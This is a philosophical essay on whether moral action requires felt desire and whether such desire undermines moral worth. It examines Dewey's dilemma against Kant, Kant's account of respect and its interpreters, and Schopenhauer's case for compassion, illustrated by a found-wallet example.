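# Whether acting on a moral end requires felt desire, and whether felt desire spoils the moral motive

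## Dewey's dilemma and the four premises behind it

Moral motivation is the branch of ethics and psychology that deals with how people come to act on their moral judgements. Someone who judges an act wrong usually has some inclination to avoid it, and philosophers disagree about where that inclination comes from. They also disagree about moral worth, the credit a right action deserves for its motive. One question is whether a right action done because the person wants to do it has less moral worth than one done because it is right. In *Outlines of a Critical Theory of Ethics* (1891), the American philosopher John Dewey connected the two disputes in a criticism of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher who held that an action has moral worth only if the agent does it from duty.

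Dewey makes the criticism in section XXIX of the book. An end is whatever an agent acts to bring about or to honour. Dewey writes that conceiving of an end is "purely intellectual" and does not by itself move anyone to act. The agent must first feel the end as valuable, and as more valuable than his or her present condition. The end must "interest" the agent, in Dewey's word, and so excite desire. Kant, however, excludes feeling from the moral motive. He calls feelings such as pity or fear pathological, meaning that they arise from our being affected through the senses. On Dewey's reading, Kant takes all such feelings to be connected with pleasure. Pleasures differ from person to person and, in one person, from moment to moment, so they cannot supply a law that holds for everybody.

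Kant now faces a dilemma. If the moral law produces no feeling, nothing moves the agent to obey it. If it does, that feeling is by Kant's own account a desire for pleasure, and it spoils the morality of the act.

### The argument in four steps

Dewey did not number his premises, but the argument needs these:

1. The mere thought of an end moves no one.
2. What moves an agent is felt interest: the agent feels the end as worth having.
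3. Every feeling that moves an agent is pathological, that is, at bottom a desire for pleasure.
4. An action moved by such a desire is not moral.

Premises 2, 3 and 4 together imply that no action is moral. By premise 2, a felt interest moves the agent in every action. By premise 3, that interest is a desire for pleasure, and by premise 4, an action moved by such a desire is not moral.

That derivation does not use premise 1. Premise 1 supports premise 2, because if thought alone is not enough, something has to be added to it, and Dewey adds feeling. Premise 1 is still worth numbering separately, because a philosopher can accept it and add something other than feeling.

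Dewey believed premises 1 and 2, took premises 3 and 4 from Kant, and offered the conclusion, which he did not believe, as proof that Kant's theory makes moral conduct impossible. Those who think that reason or belief alone can move us reject premises 1 and 2. Humeans, who trace every action to a desire joined with a belief, keep premise 1 but can reject premise 2, since a desire may move us without our feeling it. Kant makes one exception to premise 3, for respect, a feeling that he thinks reason itself produces. Dewey and the German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer reject premise 3 for ordinary feelings such as love and compassion, and so deny that such feelings spoil an act.

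These positions can be told apart with the example of a woman who finds a wallet on a park bench, with the owner's address inside, and returns it. She may act only on the thought that this is right, without any feeling. She may act from sympathy, because she imagines the owner searching his pockets. Or she may act from respect for duty. Her behaviour would look the same to an observer in each case.

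If premise 1 is true, the bare thought does not move her to act. Fellow-feeling does, but under premises 3 and 4 she earns no moral credit, because her real aim was her own pleasure or relief from her own discomfort. Respect is the contested case. If it is a feeling like any other, it fails for the same reason as fellow-feeling, and if it is not a feeling, it fails for the same reason as the bare thought. Kant therefore needs respect to be a feeling that differs from all the others.

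The dilemma conflates the questions of whether action requires a desire, whether the agent must feel that desire, and whether acting from it makes the act less worthy. Answering yes to one does not settle the others. One could hold that the woman must have wanted to return the wallet, that she need not have felt this desire, and that having it reflects only well on her.

### Whether action needs a desire

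The idea that thought alone cannot move anyone to act goes back at least to the fourth century BC. In *Nicomachean Ethics* (book VI, chapter 2), Aristotle wrote, "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing", but he immediately made an exception for practical intellect, which aims at an end. He held that choice originates in desire together with reasoning about how to reach an end. In *On the Soul*, he said more bluntly that mind never produces movement without appetite. The translator uses "appetite" there for every kind of desire, including the rational wish for what one takes to be good, and Aristotle adds that people who act on calculation also act on wish.

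Aristotle therefore supports premise 1 but gives little support to the premises that follow it. In the *Ethics*, where "appetite" has a narrower sense, he says that appetite concerns the pleasant and the painful and that choice concerns neither, which comes close to denying premise 3.

Premise 1 also has a weaker and a stronger reading. On the weaker reading, a thought never moves anyone unless a desire is present too. On the stronger, the desire must have been there already, and the thought cannot have produced it. Aristotle's remarks support only the weaker claim. In *De Motu Animalium*, he calls desire the "last or immediate cause of movement" and says it arises after perception, or after imagination and conception. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* describes some present-day rationalists who hold the same view. They think the belief that one is obliged to give $200 to Oxfam can itself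 produce the desire to give it, which then leads to the gift. Dewey's argument still applies to them, because it requires only that a desire be in place when the agent acts, wherever it came from. A rationalist who grants that much has to dispute a later premise.

Much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from people who make moral judgements but are not moved to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes the "amoralist" as an apparently rational and strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgements but remains utterly indifferent to them. Suppose such a person finds the wallet, agrees that she ought to return it, and keeps the cash without a pang. Her case shows at most that a moral judgement sometimes fails to motivate. It does not show that the honest finder has something extra that the amoralist lacks, because a judgement could be sufficient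 to motivate in normal conditions and still fail in abnormal ones. The amoralist also may not really judge that she ought to return the wallet, and may only know that other people would say so.

The best-known modern relative of Dewey's argument is what the contemporary philosopher Michael Smith called "the moral problem", a conflict among three claims. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) sets them out: moral judgements express beliefs, moral judgements motivate, and motivation requires a desire, which is a different kind of state from a belief. Each claim is plausible, but the three are hard to hold together. If the woman's judgement about the wallet is only a belief, and beliefs need help from desires to motivate, we still have to explain how the judgement gets her to the door. Smith's problem doesn't concern feeling or moral worth, so a philosopher could solve it completely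 without addressing premises 3 and 4.

Dewey came to doubt that the mind is inactive until something moves it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, his later psychology makes activity the default state of human beings. Small children are constantly in motion with no end in view. A newborn first cries from hunger without any purpose. Only after noticing that crying brings food does it cry in order to get food, which is its first action on a desire. If this is right, the question of what moves people to act is partly a bad one, though I doubt that this helps Kant much.

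 Even someone who is already on the move needs something to turn her towards the owner's house and away from her own.

### Whether the agent must feel the desire

Premise 2 goes further than premise 1 because Dewey argues that desire is a tension. On his account, the agent anticipates a better state with pleasure and, by contrast, feels the present one as a lack. A mind that felt only pleasure would have no reason to act. This description fits hunger very well, but it fits an act like posting a letter less well.

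Whether moral action requires desire depends largely on what a desire is. A felt desire is present in experience, as a pull, a craving or the appeal of its object. A dispositional desire is a standing tendency to act to bring something about, whether or not the agent feels anything. The two usually occur together. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, feels an urge to if she has to wait, finds the thought of tea pleasant and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects, if any, makes her state a desire.

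On the most widely held theory, a desire is just a tendency to act. To want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will get one tea, and pleasant thoughts of tea often accompany the desire but are not part of it. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account of this kind as defining desire by its role, together with belief, in producing action, and not by any particular feeling. A rival theory ties desire to pleasure. On this theory, to want tea is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems that one has tea and displeased when it seems that one has none. Even then, a person can want tea at a moment when she feels nothing, because she need only be disposed to have these feelings.

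A desire can also affect what someone does without being felt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person whose wish for a new inkstand makes him clumsy enough to break the old one, though the wish never affects his thoughts or feelings. Similarly, a woman who is used to returning lost property might drop off a wallet while planning dinner. If she wants to return it but feels no desire to, premise 2 is false, and the dilemma fails whatever is true about pleasure. One objection is that calling her desire a disposition only restates that she tends to do this sort of thing, without explaining what makes her do it. Carolyn Morillo, who defends the pleasure-based theory, makes a similar argument that desires must be more than tendencies to act because they explain actions.

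The contemporary philosopher Peter Carruthers holds a view related to Premise 2. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. When a person imagines doing something, the brain's evaluative networks respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, and that response becomes part of how the person represents the outcome. He distinguishes desires in this sense from goal states, which he says many philosophers confuse with desires. But Carruthers also thinks that pleasure can be unconscious, as with the reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat. So he makes pleasure part of every desire but, unlike Dewey, doesn't require every desire to be felt.

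### Whether the desire spoils the act

Premise 3 joins two separate claims, that feeling comes through the senses and that it aims at pleasure. Dewey has Kant exclude feeling because it is "pathological or related to pleasure as the object of desire", but the second description does not follow from the first. Even if the woman's pity reaches her through the senses, she may not be after pleasure. Perhaps she wants the owner to have his wallet back, and is pleased when he does because that was what she wanted. Dewey borrows a comparison from the psychologist William James: no steamer goes to sea without burning coal, but it does not follow that steamers go to sea in order to burn it. Dewey thinks Kant and the hedonists, for whom pleasure is the good, both mistook pleasure for the object of desire and drew opposite conclusions from this.

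One can reject premise 4 while accepting premise 3. In *Human motives*, Carruthers (2024) defends a form of motivational hedonism, the theory that people do everything to gain pleasure and avoid displeasure, but still allows for genuine altruism and motives of duty. If that combination is coherent, then even if pleasure helped bring the woman to the door, it doesn't follow that she came for her own sake.

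What causes an action is different from what justifies it. Dewey imagines a parent asking a child why he hit a playmate. "Because I was angry" gives the impelling cause. The child's end was to get even, and Dewey at first uses the word "motive" only for the end, though in the ordinary broad sense a motive is whatever moves someone to act. Neither the anger nor the end shows that the blow was justified. Philosophers now distinguish motivating reasons from normative ones, and some claim to find a precursor of this distinction in Francis Hutcheson's work of 1728. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* defines a motivating reason as one for which a person acts, and a normative reason as a consideration that counts in favour of acting.

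The fact that the wallet belongs to somebody else is a reason to return it, whether or not the finder cares. A twinge of sympathy may move her to return it without making the act any less justified, but we can't infer her motive from the justification. Moral worth depends on how the two are connected. A finder who returns the wallet only for the reward does the right thing, but her act has no moral worth, because the reward is not what makes returning the wallet right. The sympathetic finder is a harder case for Kant. She acts for the owner's sake, and his loss is a good part of what makes returning the wallet right, even if it took a feeling to make her appreciate that.

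## Kant: reason produces its own feeling

Kant would give the sympathetic finder no moral credit because she acts from inclination, his word for a habitual desire that rests on feeling. He thinks inclination leads people to do right only by luck, cannot support a law that binds everyone, and always serves the agent's own happiness. Premise 3 includes only the last of these objections, so Kant would still have the other two reasons to exclude inclination if premise 3 were false.

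### Why inclination cannot be the moral motive

Kant makes the complaint about luck in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). When people do what the moral law requires, but for some other reason, he calls the agreement between their conduct and the law "contingent and precarious", because the same motive will lead them to break the law on other occasions. Suppose the woman opens the wallet and finds it belongs to a landlord who once evicted her. Her sympathy may vanish, even though the money is still his.

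In *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant argues that a principle based on desire for an object may serve as a person's maxim, the rule on which she personally acts, but can't be a law for all rational beings. If she adopts a principle only because she wants the object it promises, her choice depends on the pleasure she expects from that object. Nobody can know without experience whether the idea of a given object will please her, pain her or leave her indifferent. Even if every finite rational being happened to enjoy the same things, that would be a coincidence, and their conduct would be necessary only in the way that yawning is when people see others yawn.

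Kant gives an example close to the wallet case. A man holds a deposit whose owner has died without leaving any record of it, and the man's maxim is to increase his fortune by every safe means. He asks whether everyone could be free to deny a deposit that no one can prove. Nobody would make deposits under such a law, so the maxim fails. This test rules out acting from greed, but it does not obviously rule out acting from sympathy, since everyone could follow a maxim of returning lost property to worried owners. To reject sympathy as a moral motive, Kant must add that the finder adopted even this good maxim only because of how she happens to feel.

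Premise 3 comes from the complaint about happiness. Kant holds that all principles resting on an expected pleasure are of one kind and belong to self-love, however refined the pleasure. A man may return a rare book unread so as not to miss a hunt, or leave a fine speech so as not to be late for dinner. He may turn away a poor man whom he usually enjoys helping, because he has just enough money for the theatre. Kant argues that he can weigh these things against one another only by comparing how much pleasure he expects from each. Kant likens him to someone who wants gold to spend and doesn't care whether it came from a mountain or from sand.

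This is the weakest of the three complaints. A person who misses a play to sit with a sick friend has ranked the two, but she can prefer one without comparing how much pleasure each would bring. Walschots (2024), in *Incentives of the Mind*, notes that scholars still disagree about whether Kant thought all non-moral desires aim at pleasure.

Kant could give up hedonism and still deny that the sympathetic finder's act is moral. He could say that every ordinary feeling depends on how a person happens to be constituted, and that an act based on such an accident is not moral. Dewey's dilemma would still apply, with accident in place of pleasure. Critics who want to defend love and pity as moral motives therefore have to answer this argument as well as refute hedonism.

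Kant concludes from these complaints that either human beings have no higher desires at all, or reason can determine the will by itself, without any intervening feeling, "not even of pleasure in the law itself".

### How much of premise 2 Kant grants

Taken on its own, that remark rejects premise 2, but Kant had granted much of the premise three years earlier. In a passage from the last part of the *Groundwork*, quoted in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation* (Ware 2014), he admits that beings with senses can will what reason alone prescribes only if reason can induce in them "a feeling of pleasure or of delight in the fulfillment of duty". He adds that no one can explain how reason does this, because we know causes only within possible experience, and a thought with nothing sensible in it lies outside that limit.

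Kant uses this ignorance as a defence. As Ware reconstructs the argument, a critic who insists that reason cannot produce such a feeling claims to know something about reason that nobody knows. This answers a supposed proof that moral motivation is impossible, but it is no evidence that reason ever does produce the feeling.

Kant compares two cases. A man says that his lust is irresistible, but he would soon control it if he knew he would be hanged outside the house straight after satisfying it. Suppose instead that his ruler threatens him with the same death unless he gives false evidence against an honourable man. He may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he will admit that he could. Love of life easily overcomes lust, but to refuse the ruler he has to overcome love of life itself, and Kant thinks that only his awareness of duty tells him that he can. The example is good evidence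 of what people believe about themselves, but it doesn't show that a man who refused would do so without feeling, since he might also pity the person his testimony would have ruined.

The difficulty had troubled Kant for decades. In a prize essay of 1762 he praised Francis Hutcheson's work on moral feeling and left open whether feeling or cognition supplies the first principles of morality. By 1770 he had decided that moral concepts come from pure understanding. He then had to explain how they could move anyone, which is the first half of the dilemma Dewey posed more than a century later. In 1773 he told his former student Marcus Herz that the highest ground of morality must have the power to move people. Ware also quotes lecture notes in which Kant observes that someone who judges an action good is still very far from doing it. Kant said that to explain how the judgement comes to move that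 person would be to find the philosopher's stone.

His reply to the second half starts from a distinction between taking an interest in something and acting from interest, drawn in a *Groundwork* footnote that Walschots quotes. A person takes an interest in an action when she cares about the action itself, and acts from interest when she cares about some object the action will secure, so far as she finds that object agreeable. If the woman returns the wallet because she cares about doing what is right, she takes an interest in returning it. If she returns it for the warm feeling she expects on the way home, she acts from interest. Dewey's claim that an end must "interest" the agent is plausible if it means that she takes an interest in the end, but his charge that the interest spoils the act assumes that she acts from interest.

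Kant makes his largest concession in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), where he writes that in every choice, a feeling of pleasure or displeasure comes between the thought of a possible action and the deed. Through this feeling, the agent takes an interest in the action or its effect. This is very nearly premise 2. Kant distinguishes pathological feeling, which comes before the thought of the law, from moral feeling, which can only follow it. In his view, nobody has a duty to acquire moral feeling, because a person without any, whom he calls morally dead, would not notice the constraint in the thought of duty. People do have a duty to cultivate the moral feeling they already have.

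Kant argues in the *Critique of Practical Reason* that moral feeling depends on a prior grasp of the moral law. Some philosophers had held that we know what is right through a special moral sense rather than reason, because this sense makes us pleased with our good conduct and miserable about our bad. Kant answers that a wicked man could not feel remorse, or even have any idea of it, unless he were already at least half honest and cared about duty to some degree. So his grasp of duty can't come from that feeling.

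This is convincing for remorse and for pride in having done right, but it doesn't obviously cover pity, which a child can feel for a crying playmate before having any notion of obligation. Kant would agree and say this is why pity is not a moral feeling.

### How respect arises

Kant exempts the feeling of respect (*Achtung*) from premise 3. Dewey, following an older translation, calls this feeling reverence, and Kant also calls it the moral incentive. An incentive (*Triebfeder*) is whatever subjectively moves a being that does not by nature act rightly, so God, whose will always agrees with the law, has none. In the *Critique* Kant leaves aside why the law can move anyone and tries to show only what must happen to the feelings of a being who recognises the law and also has inclinations.

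Such a being first feels frustration, because every inclination rests on feeling and refusing one for the sake of duty is therefore painful. Kant calls this the first case, and perhaps the only one, in which we can work out the relation between a thought and a feeling without relying on experience.

Kant then divides self-regard into self-love, which is a person's fondness for herself, and self-conceit, which is a satisfaction with herself that leads her to treat her own wishes as if they had the authority of law. The woman on the park bench shows self-love if she would like to have the cash, and self-conceit if she thinks that wanting it, or having had a hard year, entitles her to it. When she recognises the moral law, she can keep her self-love as long as she confines it to what the law allows, and Kant calls what remains rational self-love. But she must give up her self-conceit entirely,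 because nobody has any claim to esteem until her will agrees with the law. Kant calls the experience of losing self-conceit humiliation.

Kant holds that whatever humbles us in our own judgement also awakens our respect, so far as it is something positive in itself. He thinks the moral law is positive because it is the form of our freedom. This respect matters because humiliation alone would not lead the woman to return the wallet. Kant also argues that, in the judgement of reason, removing a hindrance is equivalent to giving positive help, and self-conceit had been hindering the woman from acting on the law. He pictures a balance in which taking the weight of self-conceit off one side makes the law weigh relatively more in her judgement.

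Emptying one pan of the balance tips it the other way only if the other pan already holds something, a condition the picture leaves out. Kant thinks the condition is met, because the law determines the will directly "in the judgement of reason", and the loss of self-conceit merely lets the law take effect. On this account reason moves the will, while feeling removes an obstacle. Yet in the same chapter he calls respect, which is a feeling, the only moral motive. Commentators have had to decide which of these statements to take as the main one.

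Kant also concludes that respect is neither pleasure nor pain. The French writer Fontenelle had said that he bowed to great men but that his mind did not. Kant replies that when he meets a humble, plain man more upright than himself, his mind bows whether he likes it or not. He says people find this irksome and look for faults in the person they have to respect, sometimes even after that person has died. But someone who has given up her self-conceit never tires of contemplating the moral law and feels raised by it.

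That is evidence against applying premise 3 to respect, since people don't usually pursue a feeling that they try to get out of. A hedonist could answer that people do their duty to make the discomfort stop, and one of Kant's own examples helps the hedonist. A moderately honourable man could have escaped some unpleasant business with a harmless lie, but he told the truth, only so that he would not secretly despise himself. Kant insists that the consolation this gives is not even the smallest part of happiness, because an upright man may keep it when he finds nothing pleasant left in his life. This shows that avoiding self-contempt does not make a person happy, but the man could still have told the truth in order to avoid it.

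Kant exempts respect mainly because of its cause. In another footnote to the *Groundwork*, which both Ware and Walschots discuss, he says that we produce respect ourselves by means of a rational concept, whereas we receive other feelings through outside influence. Respect is partly like fear, because we are subject to the moral law regardless of our self-love, and partly like inclination, because we impose that law on ourselves.

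In the *Critique* chapter, Kant says explicitly that the painful side of respect is pathological, "like every feeling generally", and that a being without senses could not have it. Yet he classes respect as practical, not pathological, "on account of its origin". He therefore accepts the half of premise 3 that says respect, like any feeling, belongs to our sensibility. He denies the other half, that the feeling must be a desire for pleasure, because reason caused it. Dewey thinks this exception is arbitrary, a charge the next section examines.

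### Which part of respect moves us

Even if reason does cause respect, the feeling might arrive too late to motivate anyone. Ware calls this doubt motivational effect scepticism and illustrates it with a driver who wants to speed but slows down when he sees a police officer. The driver slows because he has decided to avoid a fine, and that decision then leaves him frustrated. If respect is likewise only the discomfort of someone who has already decided to do her duty, it doesn't explain why she did it.

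Andrews Reath, whose 1989 paper helped start the present debate, accepts this consequence. On his intellectualist reading, a person who recognises the authority of the moral law needs nothing more to move her to act, and the feeling of respect is the effect of this recognition on her inclinations. Kant, on this reading, rejects premise 2 and makes the moral law an exception to premise 1. Premises 3 and 4 are then no problem for his view, because the feeling of respect does not move anyone to act and so cannot spoil the motive.

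The reading fits Kant's statement that reason determines the will without even a feeling of pleasure in the law. It fits badly with his line in the *Critique*, which Ware cites against Reath, that the law produces "a feeling conducive to the influence of the law upon the will", and worse with his admission in the *Groundwork* that reason must be able to make us take pleasure in duty. On this reading, Kant can also answer the first half of Dewey's dilemma only by asserting that the thought of duty alone moves us.

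The choice of reading also matters outside Kant scholarship. Walschots quotes the philosophers Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols, who argued in 2010 that neuroscience counts against Kant because cognitive states do not seem to control moral behaviour independently of desire. Their objection applies to the intellectualist reading of Kant, so it does not refute his actual view if he gave feeling a causal role.

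Most commentators now think Kant held that moral motivation depends on feeling. Richard McCarty named this the affectivist reading in 1993. He agrees with Reath that moral motivation begins when someone recognises the law, but he holds that it also depends on the feeling of respect that follows. Jeanine Grenberg has defended the reading by distinguishing justification from motivation. Kant's rationalism prevents feeling from justifying the moral law, but it doesn't prevent feeling from moving people to obey it. Dewey drew a similar distinction between causes and justifications. On the affectivist reading, Kant accepts premise 2, so he has to challenge premise 3.

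Interpreters of Kant disagree about how the feeling of respect works. McCarty treats respect as a force that competes with other feelings, and as Walschots reads him, the strongest feeling settles what the person chooses. On this reading, a woman who finds a wallet returns it if her respect is a little stronger than her greed and keeps it if it is a little weaker, which seems to leave her nothing to decide.

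Patrick Frierson, in a more careful account, describes a chain in which a thought causes a feeling and the feeling causes a desire. He finds this structure in both moral and non-moral action. Walschots illustrates it with someone who sees a person drinking coffee, remembers enjoying coffee, and so comes to want some. In the moral case, awareness of the law takes the place of the sight of the coffee, and respect takes the place of the remembered pleasure. Frierson presents the chain as empirical psychology, in which each link follows necessarily from the one before. He grants that people must regard themselves as free when they deliberate, and that Kant's subject in the *Critique* is this deliberative point of view.

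Ware adopts the agent's point of view from the start. He objects that McCarty describes competing forces as an outside observer would, although Kant held that we can know almost nothing from outside about how reason acts as a cause. Ware explains self-conceit as a kind of optical illusion. Just as the moon looks larger near the horizon, our own happiness looks more important than it is, because we feel our desires before anything else and never stop feeling them. Someone who recognises the moral law sees through the illusion and feels ashamed of having given her wishes so much authority. But only a being who can choose what to treat as authoritative could have made that mistake. In noticing it, she also notices that she can act independently of her wishes, and this raises her opinion of herself. Her humiliation and self-respect therefore both concern her rational nature, and the self-respect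 moves her to act.

Ware takes from Kant the example of a person who confesses to a wrong that nobody else knows about. Confessing is painful and goes against his vanity and selfishness. But he can come to see that the demand to confess came from the better part of himself, and his humility then turns into self-esteem.

This answers the worry about timing, because the uplift is part of recognising the law, not an effect of deciding to obey it. But it leaves Dewey room to object. Ware describes the positive side of respect as a pleasure that people take in themselves. If this pleasure moves the woman to return the wallet, she may seem to be doing it in order to feel elevated. Ware can reply that the pleasure comes from her awareness of her freedom and is not her aim. This is a good reply, but the sympathetic finder can also say that pleasure is not their aim.

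Another difficulty is that few people can recall feeling humbled by the moral law and then uplifted. Ware raises this objection and answers that Kant is describing what any rational being with feelings must experience, not generalising from what particular people report. If so, a survey couldn't refute Kant, but it is hard to say what would count against him. His mechanism is most believable when someone who finds a wallet is tempted to keep it. A woman who hands one in while planning dinner, and never thinks of keeping it, has no inclination to frustrate and no visible conceit to lose. Kant has to say either that she feels respect without noticing it or that she isn't acting from duty.

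Walschots thinks that commentators have misunderstood the word "incentive". Kant taught from a textbook by Alexander Gottlieb Baumgarten, an earlier rationalist philosopher, and in the *Critique* he uses Baumgarten's Latin term for an incentive. For Baumgarten, an incentive is the ground of a desire rather than a desire itself. It is an "impelling cause" that encourages a person to desire something without making that desire necessary. Baumgarten thought that such causes were cognitions of the good, and that people always choose what they judge best on balance. Walschots argues that Kant gave the same role to feelings. On this reading, awareness of the law necessarily produces respect, and respect encourages the desire to do what is right, but the person may still not form that desire.

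Part of Walschots's case is that Kant means more by "desire" than most philosophers do now. For Kant, someone who desires something is already setting about bringing it into existence, and a desire the person does nothing about is only a wish. Kant's sense therefore differs from both felt and dispositional desire. Walschots concludes that if the feeling of respect made desire in this sense inevitable, everyone aware of the moral law would obey it, since everyone aware of it feels respect. But Kant plainly thinks that scoundrels know the law and break it. A free choice must therefore come between the feeling and the desire.

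On this reading, Kant accepts premise 1 and most of premise 2. A feeling is necessary for moral action but never sufficient. The textual support is uneven, because the clearest statements of the chain from thought to feeling to desire come from students' notes of Kant's lectures. It is often unclear in these notes whether Kant was giving his own view or explaining Baumgarten's. Walschots acknowledges this, and also that Kant never makes the role of impelling causes explicit in his account of moral motivation. Walschots's strongest argument is that the reading leaves room for the freedom Kant insists on in his published works.

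### The rule a person makes of her feelings

Kant states that freedom most clearly in *Religion Within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he writes that no incentive can determine a free person to act except insofar as he "has incorporated it into his maxim". The Kant scholar Henry Allison named this the incorporation thesis. On this view, a feeling leads a person to act only if she treats it as a reason, by adopting a general rule of acting on feelings of that sort.

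Suppose the woman with the wallet feels sorry for its owner. She might adopt the rule of returning lost property when she feels sorry for the owner, or the rule of returning it because it belongs to someone else. She returns the wallet under either rule, and her pity may be just as strong. But only the first rule would let her keep the landlord's money if she didn't feel sorry for the landlord.

The thesis requires a change to premise 4. In Dewey's version, Kant condemns an action because a certain kind of feeling moved the agent. But if feelings move people only through the rules they adopt, Kant should condemn an action for its rule, and only when the rule makes the feeling the agent's reason for acting. With premise 4 amended this way, Dewey's conclusion no longer follows. Even if premises 2 and 3 show that nobody acts without some ordinary feeling, they don't show that everyone adopts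 that feeling as their reason. This is a better defence of Kant than the special status of respect, because it would still work if respect turned out to be a feeling like any other.

Kant is still strict about other motives. In the *Critique* he calls it dangerous to let them even co-operate with the moral law. He allows a person to use the pleasures of a decent life to offset the attractions of vice, but not as any part of what moves her when duty is in question. Walschots reports that in the *Religion* Kant distinguishes people for whom the law alone is a sufficient incentive from those who also need ambition, self-love or even a kindly instinct such as sympathy. The woman's pity is harmless if she would have returned the wallet without it, but it counts against her if she needed it. A later section considers whether that is a fair test of moral worth, along with Kant's cheerless philanthropist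 and the duty to cultivate sympathy.

The test is hard to apply. Kant compares the moral philosopher to a chemist who adds alkali to a solution of lime in acid. The acid leaves the lime and combines with the alkali. Similarly, if we remind someone ready to lie for profit that liars are worthless, his reason turns from profit to truthfulness. But this experiment shows only what he approves of on reflection. He may agree that the lie would be contemptible and tell it anyway. If he tells the truth, his agreement doesn't show whether he could have done so without help from his feelings.

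The incorporation thesis also shifts one difficulty without resolving it. Dewey could ask what moves the woman to adopt the better rule. If a further feeling does, she must first incorporate that feeling too, and Dewey can ask the same question again. If no feeling does, the bare thought of the law has moved her, and Kant must answer premise 1. Kant says that human reason cannot explain how a law can directly determine the will, and that this is the same problem as how a free will is possible. He has a good reply to the charge that feeling must spoil the moral motive, but his only reply to the charge that thought alone moves no one is that its power to do so cannot be explained.

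## Dewey, Schopenhauer and the case for ordinary feeling

Kant admitted that he could not explain how the thought of a law moves anyone. Schopenhauer (1903) argued in *The Basis of Morality*, first published in German in 1840, that such a thought moves no one. He wrote the essay for a competition held by the Danish Royal Society of Sciences, which refused him the prize although he was the only entrant, partly because he had been rude about Fichte and Hegel.

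Schopenhauer and Dewey both accept premises 1 and 2 in substance and think that ordinary feelings can be moral motives. They disagree about what qualifies a feeling as a moral motive.

### Why a formula cannot be an incentive

Kant removes from the moral law everything that comes from experience, including every feeling and natural inclination, which leaves only the idea of a rule valid for everybody. Schopenhauer asks why anyone would look for such a rule. A man busy with his own affairs has no reason to wonder whether everyone could act on his maxim unless something moral already moves him. That earlier influence would then be the real moral incentive, and without it egoism will decide what he does, because nothing opposes it. Schopenhauer thinks an abstract principle is about as much use against passion as a syringe against a great fire. He concludes that a moral incentive must press on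 us "without waiting for us to begin our search", and strongly enough to overcome egoism at least some of the time.

Kant could answer that people already feel the law's constraint, as a man does when his ruler orders him to give false evidence, rather than first working out the law and then deciding to care about it. Schopenhauer replies that a constraint people find in themselves is a fact of experience, and Kant had refused to base morality on any such fact. He accuses Kant of softening this refusal in the second *Critique*, where the law becomes "in some sort a fact" of pure reason.

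But respect, as Kant describes it, seems to pass Schopenhauer's test, since Kant says his mind bows to an upright man whether he likes it or not. Schopenhauer therefore has to show that Kant misdescribes respect. He points out that Kant explains *Achtung* as the subordination of one's will to a law, and says that the proper German word for this is *Gehorsam*, obedience. He thinks Kant chose the grander word to hide that he had taken the idea of a moral command from theology. In Schopenhauer's view, someone who obeys an absolute command from an unknown power acts from fear of what will happen otherwise, and that is egoism. He also counts as egoistic anything we do to keep up a high opinion of our own worth or dignity. This covers Kant's man who told the truth so that he would not despise himself, and it threatens any reading on which respect moves us by raising our self-esteem.

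Kant answers the charge of fear by saying that we give the moral law to ourselves. Puryear, in *Schopenhauer's Rejection of the Moral Ought*, thinks this explains why the law has authority over us but not how it binds us. He imagines that on his way to class he meets someone who needs medical help. If he stops for a moral reason of his own, that reason guides his will. Only something imposed from outside, such as a threat, could constrain it.

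Even if Puryear is right about binding, his example counts against the claim that only fear could make someone follow a moral law, because the passer-by stops for a moral reason and isn't afraid of anything. Puryear himself rejects another of Schopenhauer's charges, that Kant simply assumes morality consists of laws, since Kant argues for this in the last part of the *Groundwork*.

### Compassion

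Schopenhauer thinks we find the moral incentive by asking what moved people to do acts that plainly have moral worth. One of his examples is the Swiss hero Arnold von Winkelried, who asked his comrades to remember his wife and child and then clasped as many enemy spears as he could. Schopenhauer cannot believe that Winkelried had a selfish purpose. He concedes that we observe only the act, not the motive, and he declines to argue with anyone who insists that every such act is selfish.

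Schopenhauer identifies the moral motive by elimination. No one acts without a sufficient motive, and every motive concerns what is good or bad for somebody (their "weal and woe"). If that person is the agent, the act is egoistic and has no moral worth. So an act has moral worth only when another person's good moves the agent directly, and Schopenhauer calls this motive compassion. Malice also concerns other people directly, but it aims at their harm.

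On this argument, an act done for the agent's own pleasure has no moral worth, so Schopenhauer agrees with Kant about premise 4. But he rejects premise 3 because he denies that compassion is a desire for one's own pleasure.

According to Schopenhauer, normally only my own pain moves me to act. For another man's pain to move me in the same way, the difference between us must to some extent disappear, and since I can't become him, this can happen only through my mental picture of him. Schopenhauer thinks we feel the pain as the other man's and never stop knowing that he is the one suffering. He rejects the Italian writer Cassina's explanation of compassion as a momentary illusion in which we imagine that the sufferer's pain is ours.

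On Cassina's account, a woman who returns a wallet out of pity is trying to relieve a pain she has mistaken for her own, so forgetting about the owner would serve her just as well. On Schopenhauer's, she wants the owner to have his money back, and forgetting about him wouldn't achieve that. Schopenhauer captures well the difference between wanting to help and wanting to feel better, but he doesn't explain how another person's pain can move us directly, which he calls the great mystery of ethics and leaves to metaphysics.

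Schopenhauer's argument by elimination is less secure than his description of sympathy. Kant would reject the step from "every act has a motive" to "every motive concerns somebody's good or harm". Suppose Kant's man with the unrecorded deposit hands the money to rich heirs he has never met, who would not have missed it. It is hard to say whose suffering moved him. Schopenhauer also limits direct sympathy to suffering. He says that other people's happiness leaves us indifferent unless they are our friends or relations, or we had earlier been sorry for them. But some people enjoy watching strangers get married, which is a reason to doubt this.

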